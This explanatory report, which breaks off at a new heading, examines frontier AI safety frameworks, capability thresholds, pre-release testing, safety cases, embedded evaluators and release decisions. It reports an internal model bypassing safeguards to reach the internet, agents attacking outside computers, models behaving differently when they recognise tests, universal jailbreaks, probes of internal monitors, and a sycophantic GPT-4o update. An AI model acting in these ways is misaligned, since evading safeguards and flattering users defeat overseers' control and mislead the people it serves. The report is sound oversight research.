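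An accident can also force a review that no rule required. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz reported.

### The thresholds companies have written

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all use capability as their main trigger, but their thresholds have different wording and consequences.

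Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, reached version 3.4 in July, which Anthropic still listed as the newest in December. It has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** A model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic must then keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include programs that block dangerous answers and measures against theft of the weights.
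- **New weapons.** With the model, a well-funded team could develop a weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic must extend the same protections to more kinds of use.
- **Sabotage.** A model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic must publish an account of the model's abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk.
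- **Automated research.** AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or is probably a large part of the reason that AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic must then pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats.

Anthropic's rules cover some models used only by its staff. If the company decides that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff can therefore use the model before outsiders learn about the risk.

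OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The framework also covers important agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff use. If a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall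 risk.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might evade human control. One of the AI research levels is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Before launching a model that reaches a level, the company must review a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. The third version extended this review to large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced research levels.

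Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with disasters to be prevented, such as an automated attack on a well-protected company network. If a model would "uniquely" enable such a disaster and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would give significant help but not uniquely enable the disaster, Meta would not release it and would restrict access to a small research team. Despite this limit on internal access, the framework did not treat a model's use by staff as a separate danger. In 2026, Meta broadened the policy into its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the risks.

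The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as the threshold. OpenAI compares the biological help a model gives with what tools offered in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" suggests that a model might fall below the threshold if rival products already gave the same help. If every company reasoned that way, all their models could become more dangerous without any of them crossing the threshold.

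### From a pledge to pause to version 3.0

Anthropic has changed its policy more openly than its competitors have changed theirs, and its revisions show how hard it is to keep to a threshold once crossing it becomes expensive. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to having safeguards that kept the risk acceptable before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe. Originally, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a given capability, it would have the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a package of safeguards, in place or would pause. The company defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

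Anthropic's pledge always had an exception for competitors, but in 2023 it was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. By the second version, the exception applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund trace this history in a footnote and conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle.

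The company also made smaller changes. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it changed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It removed the language that implied a pause and stopped specifying safeguards for levels further ahead. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the duty to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of such a model. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that its newest model did not cross that threshold, but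 admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

The rewrite also reversed the exception for competitors. Previously Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from more modest ones and promises more in certain circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. If only one rival finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

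Two kinds of publication replaced the pledge. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that sets out the risk remaining after safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the explanation depends heavily on the risks other companies already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals. One was to build an in-house method that would find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished the work in October 2026, almost three months early.

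Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that test results were too unclear to make a strong public case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND considers its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add another reason. The company had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

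Critics answered that a promise means nothing if a company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. They argued that Anthropic would have paused only if its leaders had wanted to, whatever the policy said, and that it had let people believe otherwise. Williams and Freund partly agree. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because they had doubted that it would ever pause.

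The critics are right about the pause, since Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to act on it. But a revisable policy can still change what a company does when its demands are manageable. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built increasingly accurate programs for blocking dangerous content, and it credits the policy for this work. The old policy therefore seems to have set a deadline for safeguards the company could manage, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped the company from building a model.

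### A threshold that is hard to read

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews, redefined the threshold for new weapons and stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no rule requires it. It had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. In April it specified that "doubling" referred to the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

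The policy gives an example of doubling. If a normal period brings three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. At twice the speed, the same period brings two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold (9 × 9).

The company's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In the example above, that would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations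 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because test scores reveal faster research only after it has happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check, and Zinner notes that in the filing Anthropic did not identify the models or say how much acceleration it expected.

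Under the 2026 policy, meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Twenty days later Anthropic nevertheless announced its delay to pretraining, which Amodei called proactive. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that companies can afford short delays, but it does not refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because six weeks is much shorter than the years a company might need to make its models safe from state spies.

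### Perplexity as a common limit

Each company's thresholds depend on its own tests and judgement, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because every developer could measure it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published OpenAI's own record as a first step, although competitors would benefit from knowing where the company stood.

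To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and notes the probability *p* that it gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If better training raises the probability to one in eight, the perplexity falls to 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

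Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and wanted developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

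Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a trigger for review because it reflects improvements in prediction whatever their cause. A compute threshold would miss gains from using compute more efficiently, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration, according to a METR comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model is ready for most capability tests.

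Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss describes a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

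Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game and that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining and use the compute for reinforcement learning instead, which would make its model more capable without changing the measured value. The result also depends on the text used for the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and rival companies would need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

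Pachocki had allowed for measurements besides loss, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. The word "evolving" raises a different problem. In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes called the OpenAI essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism is too harsh if companies really have to prove their safeguards before a limit moves. But if they can move it themselves whenever they reach it, a shared limit will restrain them no more than Anthropic's pledge did.

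## Gathering the evidence a review needs

When a rule triggers a review, the developer gives the reviewers test results and a written argument. In a case METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic supported its claims with tests of general capabilities and particular dangers, an audit of its models' behaviour, observations of released models, comparisons with earlier models and descriptions of safeguards. It also included trials on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and said its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

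### Testing the model, its safeguards and its users

A capability test records whether a model succeeds at a task. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, so testers need tasks hard enough to make it fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

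A model's abilities also depend on its harness, the software that connects it to tools and lets it work as an agent. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, said Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reviewers therefore need a description of the harness to know what a test score measures.

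Developers test safeguards by paying people to attack them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to a UK government summary of the institute's first trends report, the time its staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Those hours measure the effort of the first attacker, and if that person publishes the method, others need only copy it.

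Companies also need to test the systems that monitor their own AI agents. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in an exercise published in March 2026. Later in the year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities.

Neither kind of test measures how much a person gains from using the model, so researchers run randomized trials. They give one group of volunteers the internet and the other the internet plus the model, then set both the same task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that takes the same skills as a dangerous one. Suppose 8 of 40 people succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate from 20% to 35%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit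 the data reasonably well, runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect even though the data are also consistent with the model more than doubling a novice's chance of success. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many volunteers, and these studies are already too slow to keep up with new models.

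### A short safety case

A pile of results does not explain why a system is safe enough to release. A safety case does, by stating a claim and setting out the argument and evidence for it. Here is an invented one for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers:

- **Claim.** Releasing the chatbot will not enable people without expert training to make a biological weapon.
- **Argument.** The model knows enough to help, but a filter blocks dangerous answers. A full set of instructions would take dozens of answers, and staff would notice the attempts and close the account.
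- **Evidence.** The filter blocked all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. Hired specialists needed 40 hours to get past it. In a rehearsal, staff closed 19 of 20 suspicious accounts within a day.
- **Weakest link.** The argument assumes that each dangerous answer is a fresh obstacle. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could reuse it for every question and spread the questions over many accounts.

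A reviewer who reads this knows to ask next for a test in which specialists with a working jailbreak and fifty accounts try to collect the full instructions before anyone stops them.

Real safety cases also have weak points. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

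OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because AI models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

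### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The filter in the invented case blocked all 3,000 dangerous requests, which sounds close to perfect. To see what that result allows, suppose the filter fails at a true rate of *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

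The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000. If people send a billion such requests a day, the tests are compatible with a million failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but that can't be established from the tests alone. The company would need three billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

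The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 30 basic requests and reworded each one 100 times, the filter may treat all 100 versions of a request alike. If it does, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is about 1 in 10. Reviewers should therefore ask how the testers produced their requests as well as how many they used.

Attackers can also try again. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 at random, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Adding a second filter with the same failure rate would cut the overall rate to one in a million, but only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. A request in a rare language, for example, might get past both.

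Clean test results are good evidence that a failure is uncommon, but much weaker evidence that it will never happen in a billion uses. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the safety case has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as how quickly staff would notice a failure and how much harm it could do before they stopped it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even three billion tests would give misleading results if they differed from real use. Testers tend to write short, clear requests in English, while users hold long conversations, attach documents and connect the model to their email. Testers may also receive an earlier version of the model than the one the company releases.

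AI models pose an unusual problem because they can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of testing and oversight affects what models do. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the 3/*n* bound applies only to its behaviour under observation.

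*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts at AI companies, governments and elsewhere to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment and to monitor afterwards. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic so that a model is less likely to suspect a test, and they can look for signs of suspicion in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Reading the chain of thought helps only as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

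Another remedy is to combine tests with records of real use. Apollo plans to examine four claims about OpenAI's models, quoted in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Records of internal use might reveal that a model behaved well only in tests. But those records are reassuring only if the fourth claim is also true, because otherwise an attempt could go unnoticed.

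### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers have no stake in the launch date, but the developer decides when they get the model. The best public list of access periods is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It omits the many launches for which nobody disclosed an access period, so it may not represent the whole industry.

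| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers (hired attackers) | About 2½ months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
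| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside testers' access fell from months to days in 2024, though the early and late figures are not quite comparable because the GPT-4o figure covers a whole programme in which outsiders tried successive versions. Individual testers may have had much less time. From late 2024, the usual period was one to three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch, the only case in the table from o1-preview onwards that comes close.

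Testers can conclude less when they have little time with a model. Apollo received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, so it declined to give a formal assessment, which was more informative than a rushed one would have been.

By September 2026, METR had somewhat longer access but relied more on the company's own data. It had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including the model's visible reasoning (METR, 2026). METR ran few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

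The larger change in 2026 was that outsiders began to examine companies between launches. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such a review does not have to finish before a product goes on sale, and it can cover models that only the company's staff use.

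### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no amount of extra time with the finished model would be enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester with access only to the finished model cannot check for either kind of danger. Apollo says such testing could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

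Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them. He wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun with METR. According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, were in place by the end of November.

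Six METR employees have desks and company laptops at Anthropic, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, without revealing the deleted information.

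Deeper access has so far come with more secrecy. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in March, it examined five deletions and thought that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic deleted far more from METR's November assessment of automated research, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's judgement about the withheld evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

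OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for deletions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete findings.

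Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee contacts the assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that outside researchers find out what they have missed by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships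 over time.

### Who pays, and what independence would look like

METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it free access to their models, and it evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A firm that hopes to win other business from an AI company, as a large consultancy might, would need to disclose this.

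An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still not be a meaningful check on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally disqualify an auditor. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

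Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has, however, shown more independent judgement than Gyges allows. It said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic said it had not reached. Anthropic kept working with METR after the May finding.

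The contract between a company and its evaluator would give stronger evidence of independence. An evaluator is more clearly independent if the company cannot end the arrangement early because of a bad report, and if the evaluator chooses its own staff and questions and publishes every refusal of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which can reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. Money from a government or a common fund would also help, since donors can have ties to AI companies. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

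## Making the decision to release, delay or stop

Once reviewers have the test results and the safety case, somebody has to make a go/no-go decision: proceed, proceed with conditions, delay or stop. Whoever makes it also accepts or refuses the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguards are in place. Almost any procedure will give the right answer when the evidence is clear, so procedure matters more when the evidence is mixed and a launch date is close.

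### Who recommends, who decides and who can refuse

The people who built a model know it best, and they usually want to release it. If they write the case for release, it will be well informed but may play down bad news. A separate safety team has less motive to do that, but it depends on the builders for much of its information. A company can have the builders supply the results and the safety team write the assessment.

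Some reviewers can only make recommendations, while others can veto a release. Giving more reviewers a veto stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose five reviewers judge a model independently, and each would wrongly block a safe model one time in ten and wrongly pass a dangerous one three times in ten. If each has a veto, they will let through only about 0.2% of dangerous models (0.3⁵) but block 41% of safe ones (1 − 0.9⁵). If blocking takes three votes, they will block fewer than 1% of safe models but let through about 16% of dangerous ones. Vetoes therefore suit releases that could be catastrophic, and a majority vote suits changes that the company can undo within a day. Real reviewers read the same report and tend to make the same mistakes, so five vetoes protect less than this calculation suggests.

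When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether a company releases a model. The company can release it unless someone shows it is dangerous, or hold it back until someone shows it is safe. Anthropic's biology tests in early 2026 could neither establish the danger nor rule it out, so the two rules would have led to opposite decisions.

A reviewer who disagrees with the majority needs a way to record the reasons in a document that reaches the person who decides. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers objected, but their objections never reached the officials who gave the final approval.

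It is also reasonable to let somebody override a refusal, because reviewers who are blamed for disasters but never for delays will refuse too often, as critics say drug regulators do. But if overriding is too easy, a refusal has little force. A company can make it harder by requiring a named executive to sign a written explanation and send it to the board before the release. Reviewers can also fail by never refusing. At some financial firms, the groups that review software changes rejected none all year.

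### The rules at three AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer these questions differently in their published rules. The details for Google DeepMind come mainly from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | In-house specialists, in a Risk Report | Staff, in a safety case |
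| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No standing group; colleagues comment on the draft | Unspecified |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |
| Who else can refuse | A board committee can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases | Unspecified |
| Burden of proof | On release, once a model reaches the High threshold | On a written argument that the benefits justify the risk | On release, once a model reaches a critical level |

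OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of safety leaders from across the company. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It has no veto, and under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that also lets those leaders decide "without the SAG's participation". Only the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule OpenAI's leaders.

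These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim Constantin examines in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The dispute matters because an advisory group can't give good advice without people to assess catastrophic risks, which was that team's job.

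At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination". The officer is a member of staff who also oversees the policy and rules on what it means. The internal criticism goes to both of them and then, with their decision, to the board and the Trust, so there is a record of dissent. Since July 2026, at least 200 employees must see the full report, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review of one of its risk assessments by Claude, the company's own model, which can find errors but is hardly independent.

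The board and the Trust hear about the decision only after the executives have made it, unless a report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. If Anthropic gives its staff a new model between two reports, and the model falls within the reports' scope, Anthropic must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. By then people may have been using the model for months.

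At Google DeepMind, outsiders cannot tell who sits on the bodies that review the safety case, or whether a senior executive can overrule them.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 49% at Anthropic to 7% at Cohere, with OpenAI at 35% and Google DeepMind at 12%.

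The companies did best on go/no-go rules, which set out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and six scored 75%. They did much worse on naming the people involved. Only Microsoft clearly assigned a senior executive to manage each risk. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had a proper management committee for AI risk, and the median score for such committees was zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group but only 50% for the group's power to challenge management, though that 50% was the joint highest score. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

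A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance, while the median score is 20%. Companies could close that gap without new research, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The same approach would score only 39% for risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework promises. A firm far from the frontier can promise a lot because it is unlikely to have to act on it. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. Their scores for Anthropic describe its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. Even so, the scores show that most companies have written down when they will decide, but few have given anyone the job of arguing against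 the people who want to launch.

### A launch that testers had doubts about

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

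OpenAI's ChatGPT update had passed its review. It did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague concern. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people who had the new version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

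The numbers were poor evidence about this fault. OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It then judged the new model partly by whether users liked it in an A/B test. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model could do well in both training and the test. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on pleasing the user.

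OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some new versions early. A company that stopped for every tester's hunch would release very little, but the testers' doubts could have justified a few more days of investigation, which would have harmed OpenAI far less than the withdrawal did.

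### A test that skipped the gate

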